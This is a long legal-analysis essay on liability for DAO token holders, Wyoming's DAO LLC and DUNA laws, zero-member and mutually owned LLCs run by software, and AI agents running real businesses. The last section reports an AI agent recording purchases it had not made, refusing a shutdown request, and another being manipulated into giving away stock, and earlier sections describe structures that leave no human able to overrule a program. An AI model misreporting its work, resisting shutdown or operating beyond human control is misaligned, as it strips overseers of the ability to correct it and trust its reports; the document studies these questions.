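Chhabria thought the complaint "easily" described Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz as partners. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and Lido's website said that the firm contributed to its research and wrote code. Andreessen Horowitz had paid $70 million for tokens, announced that it would be a "governance participant" and once said what it thought Lido should focus on. Dragonfly was a closer case, but Chhabria thought the complaint adequately described it as a partner too, because it had bought $25 million worth of tokens, voted for a sale of more tokens to itself and said it looked forward to being more active in governance.

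Robot Ventures and other buyers had together bought 30 million tokens. Lido had called Robot a strategic partner and praised its expertise, and one of Robot's founders had praised Lido. But the complaint did not describe anything that Robot had done, or promised to do, in Lido's governance. Chhabria dismissed Robot from the case but allowed Samuels to try again if he found evidence that Robot had been active.

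None of the firms had sold Samuels his tokens, but they remained in the case as alleged partners in Lido. Federal securities law makes a "person" who sells unregistered securities liable, and a partnership counts as a person. Chhabria held that Lido could be a seller because it had allegedly promoted the tokens and worked to get exchanges to list them. California law makes partners liable for what their partnership owes.

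Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* criticizes the ruling for relying on the defendant firms' intentions as well as their actions, since a defendant cannot disprove an alleged intention before evidence is gathered. It also warns that early rulings matter. Once a judge allows a class action to continue, many defendants settle to avoid the cost of fighting it, so the question of who is a partner may never reach trial.

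Little seems to have happened in the case since then. The latest entry in *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*, Law360's list of news about the lawsuit, is from January 2025, when another law firm asked to help lead the case. The court does not appear to have ruled on the evidence since. Chhabria said the partnership might turn out to include only the founders, or everyone who held a token.

### A holder with 1 percent of the votes

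Suppose an unregistered DAO owes its users $10 million after a theft but has only $2 million in its treasury. Most of its token holders are anonymous, but one, a wealthy engineer in San Diego, holds 1 percent of the votes under her own name.

If she is a partner, her 1 percent does not limit what the users can demand from her. California law generally requires creditors to use up the partnership's assets first, so the users would take the $2 million from the treasury and could then collect the remaining $8 million from her.

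Her share of the votes matters only when she tries to recover some of this from the other partners. If they divide losses according to tokens, her part of the $8 million is $80,000 and the others owe her $7.92 million, but she has to find them first. If she finds solvent partners who, together with her, hold 10 percent of the tokens, and this group divides the whole shortfall in proportion to their holdings, she ends up paying $800,000. If she finds no one, she pays the full $8 million.

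Whether she is a partner depends on which case a court follows. Burns's reasoning would include her because she held tokens that gave her a vote. The CFTC's definition would include her only if she had voted. Under the theory Chhabria accepted in *Samuels*, she would be a partner only if she had taken a meaningful part in running the business. In an organization the size of Lido, 1 percent would be 10 million tokens, and Robot left the case after joining in a purchase of 30 million. She would probably be safe if she had only held her tokens, but less so if she had written code for the DAO or campaigned for proposals.

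This uncertainty also worries Goldman in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*. He does not see how to distinguish the big investors from other holders who have a say in governance, and he fears that someone who buys tokens on an exchange could take on potentially unlimited liability for what the organization did before the purchase. California law removes part of that risk, because a new partner is not personally liable for debts the partnership incurred before they joined. If the engineer bought her tokens the day after the theft, she would have a good defense against claims over that theft, but she would still be exposed to claims over any later one.

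### Whether the rule punishes participation

Miles Jennings, a senior lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz, called the Lido ruling "a huge blow" to decentralized governance, Bits of Blocks reported. He warned that any participation in a DAO, "even posting in a forum", could be enough to make a member liable, according to DL News. His firm was a defendant, but the objection does not depend on that. A DAO works only if its members read proposals, discuss them and vote. If participation creates liability, sensible holders will stay away, leaving decisions to people who are reckless, anonymous or too poor to be worth suing.

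Jennings overstates what Chhabria decided. The judge did count Andreessen Horowitz's opinion about Lido's direction, but alongside its $70 million investment and its public promise to take part in governance. He did not say that a forum post would be enough by itself. Still, he set no minimum number of tokens and listed no safe activities, so a cautious holder cannot tell what would make them liable as a partner.

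The usual reply is that the founders can avoid this problem by registering an entity. Proskauer notes that nothing prevented the bZx DAO from doing this, and that its members could still have made decisions by voting. The entity, which lawyers call a legal wrapper, could be an ordinary LLC, a nonprofit association, a foreign company or one of the forms that a few states have created for DAOs, such as Wyoming's LLC managed by smart contracts. The engineer would then risk only the value of her tokens, unless she had committed a wrong herself.

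Registering the DAO works well for the founders and for a firm investing $70 million, which can insist on a legal wrapper before it pays. It is less useful to someone who buys a few hundred tokens on an exchange, because that person cannot register the DAO alone and may not know whether anyone else has. Some of the special DAO statutes are also more burdensome than ordinary LLC law, according to Proskauer, and registration is hard to reconcile with members' wish to stay anonymous.

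A wrapper does not make up the victims' losses either. In the engineer's case, the users would collect $2 million from the treasury and lose the other $8 million. They would be better protected if the DAO had to carry insurance or keep a minimum sum in its treasury. Even without such a requirement, registration would at least give them a defendant with a name and an address, and a warning that they could not count on the holders' own money.

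### Code that nobody can change

The Ooki DAO's token holders controlled the keys to its software, and Lido's token holders chose who would use its users' ether. Tornado Cash raised a different problem because its developers had given up the power to change its main smart contracts. It is a mixer, a service that lets people put cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdraw it to a new address, which makes the money hard to trace. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying that North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder money. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the service, even if they only wanted privacy.

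Six Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions on it in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block foreign "property", and the court held that unchangeable smart contracts were not property. It reasoned that nobody could own them, because nobody could alter them, remove them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

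The software in *Van Loon* was closer than Lido to the pure software that Dolphin described, but the ruling would not have helped Dolphin much. The Fifth Circuit decided what the Treasury could block under one statute and did not decide who must pay when a business causes harm. The claim before Chhabria was against people who were allegedly using the code to run a business. A court could accept that nobody owns a program and still hold people liable for what they did with it.

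The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, is about conduct of this kind. Federal prosecutors in New York charged him in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They said that he and his colleagues had published code and had also run and profited from a service built around it, including a website that made it easy to use. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two.

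Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him despite the verdict. In August 2026 she postponed his retrial on the two unresolved charges to April 26, 2027, because that request was still pending, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). His conviction carries up to five years in prison. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, has warned that if the conviction stands, the government could prosecute any developer whose code other people later misuse.

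That would go further than the prosecutors, who based their case on the service Storm allegedly ran as well as on the code. But Storm had given up the power to change the main smart contracts, and the government still prosecuted him for what he could do around them. Someone who published the same code and did nothing else would be much harder to convict, and also hard to sue. If a user lost money through a fault in the code, there might be no treasury to claim against and no token holders who could have fixed the fault.

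## Wyoming's law for companies managed by smart contracts

Founders can protect a DAO's token holders from partnership liability by registering the DAO as a company. Wyoming adapted its LLC law for this purpose in 2021, and for about eight months the new statute also let a smart contract manage a company in place of its members.

### Registering a DAO LLC

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) defines a DAO as an LLC that declares itself a DAO. A founder creates the company by filing a public document, the articles of organization, with Wyoming's secretary of state. The company must have at least one member, who need not be the founder. The articles must warn that members' rights may differ materially from those in other LLCs. The company also needs a registered agent, a person or firm in Wyoming that accepts legal papers for it. A plaintiff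 would therefore not have to deliver papers through a help chat box, as the CFTC did with Ooki.

The articles must identify every smart contract used directly to run the DAO. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023), a web link or the contract's blockchain address is enough. The DAO must amend its articles whenever it changes a smart contract. Outsiders can therefore find the code, but the statute does not require anyone to test it. It also does not require the DAO to carry insurance or keep a minimum sum in its treasury.

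Wyoming had 472 active DAOs in May 2025, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Summary of Proceedings* (2025). This figure does not show how much of their management those DAOs leave to software.

### Eight months of algorithmic management

The 2021 statute let founders choose between a "member managed" and an "algorithmically managed" DAO. In the second type, the smart contract managed the company unless the articles or operating agreement provided otherwise. This gave a program legal authority, which VITAL never had, but the company was still the legal person that owned the assets and owed the debts.

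The legislature had not fully worked out what algorithmic management meant for a DAO's members. In a note on a draft of the bill, staff asked whether anyone could hold a membership interest in an algorithmically managed DAO (Wyoming Legislature, 2020). The final text defined membership interests only for member-managed DAOs, yet required every DAO to have a member.

In March 2022, the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* ended the choice between member-managed and algorithmically managed DAOs. The current *§ 17-31-109* of the Wyoming Statutes gives management to the members, or to "the members and any applicable smart contracts". The articles must explain how much of the members' management will be algorithmic. Every smart contract the DAO uses must also be changeable, which was previously required only of algorithmically managed DAOs. A DAO LLC therefore could not run on permanently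 fixed code like Tornado Cash's main contracts.

The 2022 act also added a rule, in Wyoming Statutes *§ 17-31-114*, that a DAO must dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can petition a court to dissolve the DAO, and the court must do so if it finds that no natural person remains in control. According to a staff comment in the Wyoming Legislature's working draft *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022), the petition was meant as a backup if no human remained in control and the usual procedures failed. A DAO must also dissolve if its members vote to end it or all withdraw, if it no longer has a lawful purpose, if an event specified in its code or articles occurs, or if it approves no proposals or takes no action for a year.

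### When the code and the articles conflict

The articles prevail over the operating agreement. A smart contract prevails over the articles, except on a few points such as the company's name and the warning to members. Suppose the articles require a two-thirds vote to spend more than $100,000, but a programmer set the threshold in the code at one half. If 55 percent of the votes favor a payment of $150,000, the smart contract makes the payment, and a member who objects cannot rely on the articles.

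This rule avoids disputes over payments that the code has already made, but it can also let a mistaken payment stand. If a fault in the code lets one member withdraw the whole treasury, that member can argue that the code allowed it and that the code prevails over the articles. The other members could respond that the withdrawal breached the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. They have few other arguments based on duty, because members owe no fiduciary duty to the company or to one another unless the articles or operating agreement create one.

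The 2022 amendments made the order of priority less clear by allowing an operating agreement to be a smart contract. Operating agreements rank below the articles and smart contracts rank above them, but the legislature did not specify which rule applies when an agreement is both.

### What registration leaves open

A registered DAO is an entity that people can sue, and its members have limited liability under Wyoming's general LLC law, which applies wherever the DAO statute does not conflict with it. Registration therefore settles the two questions that troubled the judges in the bZx and Lido cases.

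The statute does not mention developers or settle who besides the company must pay for faulty code. A programmer might be liable for negligence under ordinary tort law, as might a member who knew about a fault and could have fixed it. The requirement that code be changeable would help a plaintiff, because members could not argue that the fault was impossible to correct. But it also means someone must have the power to change the code, and a thief might steal that power, as the bZx hacker stole private keys.

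Courts in other states would probably respect the members' limited liability, since a DAO LLC is a kind of LLC and states generally apply the law of an LLC's home state to this question. Wyoming's secretary of state, however, cannot give DAOs from elsewhere a certificate of authority, the usual permission for an outside company to do business in a state.

Wyoming's classifications do not bind federal regulators. A DAO can designate its membership interests as a "digital consumer asset" in its articles, but federal law determines whether they are securities. A registered DAO that ran Ooki's trading platform would have broken the same federal rules that Ooki did. *Regulatory Clarity for Intrastate Token Issuance by Wyoming DAOs and DUNAs* (2026), a letter from American CryptoFed DAO to state legislators, illustrates that token sales remain a concern for Wyoming DAOs.

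### The nonprofit alternative

In 2024 Wyoming created another legal form for large groups, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. Fortune (2024) reported that a16z crypto, part of Andreessen Horowitz, supported the bill. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the investment firms sued in the Lido case.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) requires an association to have at least 100 members who have agreed, in writing or through their conduct, to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. Members can be people or companies. They do not have to register the association, keep a list of members or appoint an administrator. The association can own property and go to court in its own name, and members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. If a plaintiff cannot find an agent or administrator to accept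 legal papers, any member can receive them on the association's behalf.

A DUNA can run a profitable business, but it must use the profits for its nonprofit purpose and cannot pay dividends. It can pay members reasonable compensation for services, including voting, and buy back their membership interests if its rules allow. A DUNA with $50 million in profits could not divide that among its token holders, but the text seems to let it use the money to buy their tokens, which would give cash to those who sold and might raise the price of the remaining tokens. A court might treat regular buybacks as disguised dividends.

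Some projects prefer a DUNA because its members can stay anonymous and its code can be made permanently unchangeable. State senator Chris Rothfuss, whose committee sponsored the bill, gave another reason in Decential's *Wyoming State Senate Minority Leader Chris Rothfuss Shares How the DUNA Bill Came to Pass*. The federal Corporate Transparency Act would require DAO LLCs to disclose information they might find hard to collect, but it did not apply to unincorporated nonprofits in the same way. This advantage largely disappeared in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners.

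Nouns DAO, which auctions one digital artwork a day and gives each artwork one vote over the proceeds, has become a DUNA. According to Nouns DAO's *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association* (2025), the change protected its members without altering its smart contracts. But Mercury Bank refused to open an account for Nouns because it could not verify that the DAO was a DUNA. Nouns also feared that plaintiffs would dispute whether it was properly formed, and that members would face costly litigation before their limited liability protected them. It asked for an optional register of DUNAs. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) amended the DUNA law but did not create one, so Wyoming has no official count of DUNAs as it does of DAO LLCs.

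A much larger project, the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, began considering a DUNA in August 2025, when the Uniswap Foundation proposed one called DUNI for the token holders who govern the exchange's software. Uniswap Foundation's *DUNI* describes the entity as a way to sign contracts, manage the treasury and protect participants from personal liability. Tané, a delegate who votes on behalf of other token holders, supported the plan in *Tané Delegate Platform* because fear of liability had discouraged people from taking part in governance. The proposal set aside $16.5 million in tokens for legal defense and taxes, which suggests the foundation did not expect limited liability to prevent lawsuits. The proposal passed a preliminary poll, and a further vote was under way in early September, according to The Block's *Uniswap community votes on Wyoming legal entity to support offchain operations*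 (2025).

Alabama and West Virginia adopted their own DUNA laws in spring 2026 (DL News, *How Alabama and West Virginia gave DAOs a much needed win*). Courts there should find it easier to recognize a Wyoming DUNA than courts in states with no similar form.

### Tennessee, Utah and the Marshall Islands

Tennessee and the Marshall Islands passed DAO laws in 2022 and Utah followed in 2023.

| Place | Entity type | Who or what may manage | Liability shield | Human contact required |
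|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | LLC called a "decentralized organization" | Members or a smart contract | Same as an ordinary LLC | Registered agent, which can be a company |
| Utah | Separate legal form for DAOs | Members, through code and bylaws | Limited to members' contributions, with an exception for unpaid judgments | Registered agent and a public means of contact |
| Marshall Islands | LLC, for profit or nonprofit | Members or a smart contract | Same as an ordinary LLC | Local registered agent and identity checks on the largest holders |

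Tennessee and the Marshall Islands offer the choice that Wyoming abolished, so a founder who wants a smart contract to have sole authority has a better argument from the text of the law there. Under Utah's exception, if a DAO refuses to obey a court judgment, members who voted against obeying it become liable for the money in proportion to their voting rights. A member with 2 percent of the votes who opposed paying a $1 million judgment could owe $20,000. This gives members a reason to pay, but it does not help victims if the members voted to comply and the DAO has no money.

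### Whether a learning AI agent could manage

Wyoming's legislators wrote these laws for people who vote with tokens, and neither law mentions AI agents. A smart contract might pay a supplier that the members have chosen, but a learning agent might choose the supplier itself, negotiate the price and switch suppliers a month later.

The argument that an agent could manage a DAO LLC relies on the broad definition of a smart contract, which includes "any substantially similar analogue" of an automated transaction and code that relies on a blockchain. The definition does not require a human to give the instructions, so a founder could write a short smart contract that carries out every instruction signed with the agent's digital key. That contract could share in management under the current text, which does not limit how much of the management can be algorithmic.

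One argument against treating an AI agent as a smart contract is that AI models normally run on ordinary servers. The definition of a smart contract also describes instructions that depend on "specified conditions", but nobody specifies in advance all the conditions to which a learning agent will respond. If a court did treat the agent as part of the smart contract, the company might have to amend its articles every time the agent learned something. The company could not appoint the agent as an ordinary manager either, because the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Act and Close LLC Supplement* (2021) defines a manager as a person.

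Even if the first argument succeeds, the members must share in management and a human must remain in control. The statute does not define control. Suppose a DAO LLC's only member lets an agent make every decision for two years but keeps a key that can shut the agent off. She has legal authority over the company even though the agent controls it in practice. A court would probably find that she still controls the company, because the staff comment addressed DAOs that no longer had any human in control. If she lost the key and could not replace the smart contract, an interested party would have a good case for dissolving the company.

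The DUNA law requires no human control. A DUNA can govern itself "in whole or in part" through smart contracts and does not need an administrator. Any administrator it appoints must be a legal person, as must its 100 members, so an AI agent cannot fill either role. The law's broadest permission for algorithmic decisions covers only those about the DUNA's own blockchain technology, which would not obviously include hiring a lawyer or setting a price.

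Both laws are better read as allowing an agent to make most of the decisions, but only under authority that comes from the members and the smart contracts they have adopted. Nouns, which had launched an experimental AI agent called GoverNoun, evidently thought the law was unclear. It asked the legislature to expressly permit AI agents in a DUNA's administration and governance, provided that human members could override them. The 2026 amendments did not include this permission. *Proposed 2026 Interim Topics for the Select Committee on Blockchain* (Rothfuss and Singh, 2026) lists AI governance and updates to the DAO and DUNA laws as separate topics to study before the 2027 session.

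A founder who wants to remove humans altogether may do better with an ordinary Wyoming LLC. The rule requiring human control applies only to LLCs that choose DAO status, and no law requires a company run by software to choose it.

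## The zero-member LLC: a company controlled only by software

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that a founder could use an ordinary LLC to leave a program in sole charge of a company. He noted that Bitcoin lets software receive and spend money without a bank account, so a program could run a network of vending machines and pay people to restock them. But a program is not a legal person, so it could not own the machines or sue a supplier. Bayern proposed giving the program control of an LLC, which could do both.

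### The four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the construction in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it takes whatever actions a certain program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that runs the program and any rights in its code.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC without members.

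Suppose the owner of the espresso shop did this, and the operating agreement says the company accepts a supplier's offer whenever the program signs it with a particular digital key. A month after the owner leaves, the program signs an order for 500 machines. The signature binds the company because the agreement treats it as the company's decision. The company, not the program, owns the machines and owes the price, but no human inside the company can overrule the program.

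The second step depends on a broad claim in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that an agreement can give legal effect to the "arbitrary discernible states" of any process. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. For example, two farmers can agree that one will pay the other $1,000 if a certain rain gauge collects less than 10 millimeters in June. The gauge doesn't understand contracts, but a court can find out what it showed. Likewise, the program in charge of an LLC need not be intelligent, as long as someone can prove its output in court.

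The principle works less well when the output is ambiguous. If a language model writes that a deal "looks good on balance", a court would have to decide whether the company has accepted it. A founder can avoid this problem by giving effect only to signed instructions. Bayern also argues that an agreement deferring to software is definite enough to enforce, because courts enforce much vaguer contracts. The fourth step is more controversial, because under LLC statutes a company generally dissolves if it has no members.

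### When the last member leaves

More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute. Under the act, a company dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". This rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. Bayern acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight. But a comment in the 2013 revision of the act, which Bayern cites in his later essay, describes every ground for dissolution as a default rule except dissolution by a court or a state official. So an operating agreement can apparently remove the 90-day rule.

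New York's statute dissolves an LLC "at any time there are no members" but allows a gap of 180 days or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Bayern reads this as allowing any period. But the company survives only if the last member's legal representative agrees within that period to continue it and admit a new member. A founder could set the period at 500 years and argue that the company need not dissolve before then. A court might answer that the provision only gives a company time to find its next member.

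Delaware's Limited Liability Company Act is similar, and by default gives a company 90 days to replace its last member. The company avoids dissolution if the last member's representative agrees in time to continue it and admit a member, or if a new member joins under a clause written for that situation. The operating agreement can change the period and how the next member joins, but the act does not expressly let it remove the requirement to have one. Delaware's policy of giving "maximum effect" to LLC agreements would help a founder who chose a very long period, though it might not be enough.

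The zero-member LLC therefore has the strongest legal basis in states that follow the uniform act, and one such state could be enough because of the internal affairs doctrine. If a founder lost the argument and the LLC was dissolved, it would continue to exist while someone collected its assets and paid its debts. Bayern points out that this can take years and that a program could direct it, but the company is supposed to be closing its business during that time, not expanding it.

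### Two LLCs that own each other

A founder can avoid relying on an LLC with no members by forming two LLCs, A and B, and putting the same program in charge of both. The founder makes B a member of A and A a member of B, then withdraws from both. Each LLC still has one member, because a company can be a member of an LLC. Corporate statutes usually stop a subsidiary from voting shares in its own parent, but Bayern notes that the typical LLC statute has no such rule. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that a memberless LLC can last but accepts that this pair, which he calls a "dyad", would work in all or nearly all states.

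Suppose A and B own each other, A runs the espresso shop, and B has no other role. The buyers can sue A like any other company. The program has to hire a lawyer for A, or A will lose by default. If the buyers win, they can take the money in A's account, but B does not owe A's debts merely because it is A's member. The buyers might persuade a court to pierce the veil, since B is plainly a facade, but this would get them no more money.

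They would do better to sue the founder for the founder's own carelessness, perhaps in letting the program sell machines it had not secured. Limited liability does not protect the founder from such a claim.

A suit from inside the company is much less likely. A member can ordinarily sue on an LLC's behalf when its managers have harmed it, but A's only member is B, and the program that made the mistakes would also control whether B sues over them.

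The program also controls amendments. A and B can each change their operating agreement with the other's consent, so the program can rewrite both agreements unless the founder has locked them. If they are locked, nobody can adapt the companies to a new law or a changed market. Bayern and colleagues warn that such a company may become impossible to change. They add that a programmer hired to repair the system could gain great influence over the company without holding any formal position in it.

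Dissolution is outsiders' best means of control. B could agree to dissolve A, but the program controls B. A court can dissolve an LLC that cannot practicably operate under its agreement, but normally only at a member's request, and A's only member is B. The state can dissolve A without a member's request if A fails to file reports or pay fees, and Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to cancel an LLC that abuses its powers. If A ceased to exist, B would have no members and would face the 90-day rule. The program could prevent this by forming a third company, C, and making it a member of B in advance.

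### Human members without power

Bayern also describes companies whose human members cannot do anything. A founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members and require 990 of them to approve any new decision or any change to the agreement. The founder could then pay 20 of them to promise to vote against everything. At most 980 members would vote in favor, so the program would continue under the original agreement. Four people who all supported the project could get a similar result by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere.

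Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that a program could control an LLC even if, as some lawyers insist, the company must have a member. Single-member LLCs are lawful, so one cooperative person could hold the membership and leave every decision to the program. He argues that this person's formal power to change the LLC's operating agreement makes little difference, especially if a contract forbids them to use it.

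This is convincing for the 1,000 strangers but less so for a single member. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern himself calls a company with one remaining founder "fragile", because the founder could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits. Because of that power, a judge can order a sole member to stop the program, and a plaintiff can argue that it was careless not to stop it. Neither approach works well against strangers who can never assemble 990 votes. A law that merely required every LLC to have a human member would rule out the zero-member LLC but still allow companies in which no human could overrule the software.

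### Scherer's reading of the statutes

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has disputed the zero-member LLC since 2017. According to Bayern's summary, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) relies mainly on statutory definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run a company.

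Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute allows a company to survive for a time without members. The uniform act and Virginia's statute also let founders create "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until somebody needs the company, and Virginia sets no default time limit. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers would fit that definition.

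These replies show that an LLC can exist without members for a while, but not that it can do so forever, because a shelf company is expected to gain its first member and the New York company its next one. Bayern has better evidence in the uniform act, which leaves the 90-day rule off its list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change.

Scherer's objection would not prevent software from controlling a company in practice. Bayern quotes a 2017 blog post in which Scherer appears to accept a loophole that allows effective control, writing that he saw no provisions that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup". The two therefore disagree mainly about whether a company can have no members.

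### Whether courts would enforce the arrangement

No court is known to have ruled on a memberless LLC run by software, or on a pair of LLCs that own each other so that a program can run them. Critics expect judges to reject these arrangements as absurd even if a statute's wording allows them. A commentary published by PBS argues that human rights and dignity would suffer if courts upheld the two-company version.

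Bayern responds with a story about a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company that owns it. He asks what a court would achieve by declaring the company dissolved. The court would hardly return the house to the seller and let the seller keep the money, and the neighbors have suffered no legal wrong. Operating agreements are usually private, so a company might complete many transactions before anyone questioned its status. He adds that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a dubious loophole and now consider it ordinary.

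The house example favors Bayern because nobody in it has lost anything. People who had lost money would have better reasons to challenge the company. Espresso buyers who were owed money might argue that the founder never validly withdrew, then try to pierce the veil and reach the founder's savings. A supplier that regretted a contract might argue that the company had already dissolved. If the founder went bankrupt, creditors might try to recover the assets the founder had transferred. A judge could rule on any of these claims without undoing every earlier sale, for instance by ordering someone to wind up the company from then on.

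Bayern also points to legislatures' growing acceptance of software in company management, citing a Vermont law that lets some LLCs govern themselves wholly or partly through blockchain technology. Wyoming has since moved in the other direction by requiring human control of DAOs. A court could read that change as disapproval of companies without humans, or as evidence that Wyoming's legislators know how to forbid them and chose not to do so for ordinary LLCs.

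### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Bayern and colleagues also studied three European countries and found no form of company as flexible as the American LLC. A German limited company, or GmbH, can lose its only member, for example if the member dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. German scholars have debated such companies since 1915, and most think they can exist only for a transitional period before dissolving. One argument against a permanent memberless company is that it has no body to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues answer that software could make them. But German law also requires a GmbH's managing directors to be human.

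Swiss stock corporations and limited companies need at least one member and at least one human in charge. A Swiss foundation looks more suitable because it has no members, only assets that a founder has dedicated to a purpose, such as preserving an archive. However, it needs a board of trustees, normally with at least three humans, and a government authority supervises it permanently. The trustees could let a program make the decisions, but they would risk liability for those decisions as if the trustees had made them.

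A British company must have at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership doesn't need a board. It needs two members, which can both be companies, and they could agree to treat a program's acts as the partnership's own. The authors consider this the more reliable British method. They also discuss having both members withdraw simultaneously. The rule that makes a sole remaining member personally liable after six months would then not apply. But a creditor could ask a court to close the partnership, and the registrar might eventually remove it from the register because no member would be left to approve its accounts. The authors knew of no litigation over either method.

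A founder could instead form an LLC in the United States and use it to do business in Europe. According to the paper, it is unclear how far European countries would tolerate such an unusual use of a foreign company.

### Crime and competition for filing fees

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, believes that software can already control most kinds of company and wants governments to prevent this. He expects "algorithmic entities", his term for companies with no human controller, to do best in crime. He gives the example of a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in Bitcoin. Without a company, the program can collect the money but cannot lease an office, open a bank account or sue a customer. A company would give it a lawful identity, and it could hire people to appear on its behalf.

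Bayern had seen little added danger in this, because a program can already do nearly as much with one willing human collaborator. LoPucki thinks the collaborator's absence matters. Almost any human would refuse to do some of the things a program might do, and the police can threaten a human with prison. A program can also copy itself and form new companies, in some places within an hour. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 percent chance of banning such companies. If the program has a company in each, it can expect one to survive. (If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one company survives is about 65 percent.)

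He doubts that legislatures would act, because many governments earn money from registering companies. In 2005 these fees and taxes brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that banned algorithmic entities would lose some of this income without achieving much, since founders could register elsewhere and still do business in the state.

LoPucki tested Delaware's controls by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter replaced the board of directors with an LLC. Delaware accepted the filing and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. This does not show that a court would uphold the charter. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* takes the opposite view, that the law requires a corporation's managers to be human. It would allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations.

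Secrecy makes enforcement harder. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. LoPucki expected Congress to keep rejecting a law that would make companies disclose their owners. Congress later passed one, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

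LoPucki's evidence about secrecy and competition is stronger than his prediction about crime. A human criminal can already hide behind an anonymous company and a hired director, and has little reason to give up control of the profits. A more distinctive danger of a memberless company is that its program can keep running after the founder dies or goes to prison, when nobody inside the company can stop it. The state could still dissolve the company or seize its assets if it found them.

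In the journal Science in 2023, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued more optimistically that the legal system may be readier for companies led by AI than many people believe. They would give powerful AI a legal form rather than ban it, so that regulators and victims would have a definite target for legal action. They also proposed research on building legal rules into AI agents and on training other AI systems to check that the agents comply.

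A company that can clearly be sued may still have too little money to pay. The espresso buyers would recover no more from the company than before, and once the founder withdrew, they could no longer sue a current owner for failing to supervise the program.

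## AI agents running real businesses: Andon Market and Manfred

Bayern and LoPucki reasoned mostly from statutes and hypothetical companies. By 2026, AI agents were making most of the decisions in a few real businesses. One was a shop in San Francisco. Another, according to the agent's developer, was an Ohio company that the agent had set up itself.

### Project Vend

The shop grew out of an office vending machine. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a Claude model run a machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office in trials called Project Vend. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that the model did poor business and had an identity crisis. But after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", according to Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, quoted in Lichtenberg's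 *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

In December 2025 a Claude agent ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with instructions to order stock, set prices and make a profit. Reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Saporiti's *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence* notes that the giveaways included a PlayStation 5. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports a loss of more than $1,000 and adds that Anthropic found such agents still needed substantial human support.

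In its later businesses, Andon Labs divided the work among several agents. A lead agent acts as chief executive, while others handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tested an agent called Vendo by asking it to buy supplies for the event. One of them used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead, but Vendo rejected it. Vendo did worse at keeping track of dozens of requests at once. It recorded some items as bought when it had not bought them, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

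Vendo also refused a journalist's request to shut down and hand control to a human. The journalist had no authority over the business, so the refusal is not alarming in itself. Andon Labs could presumably have stopped the software without asking it.

### What Luna decides

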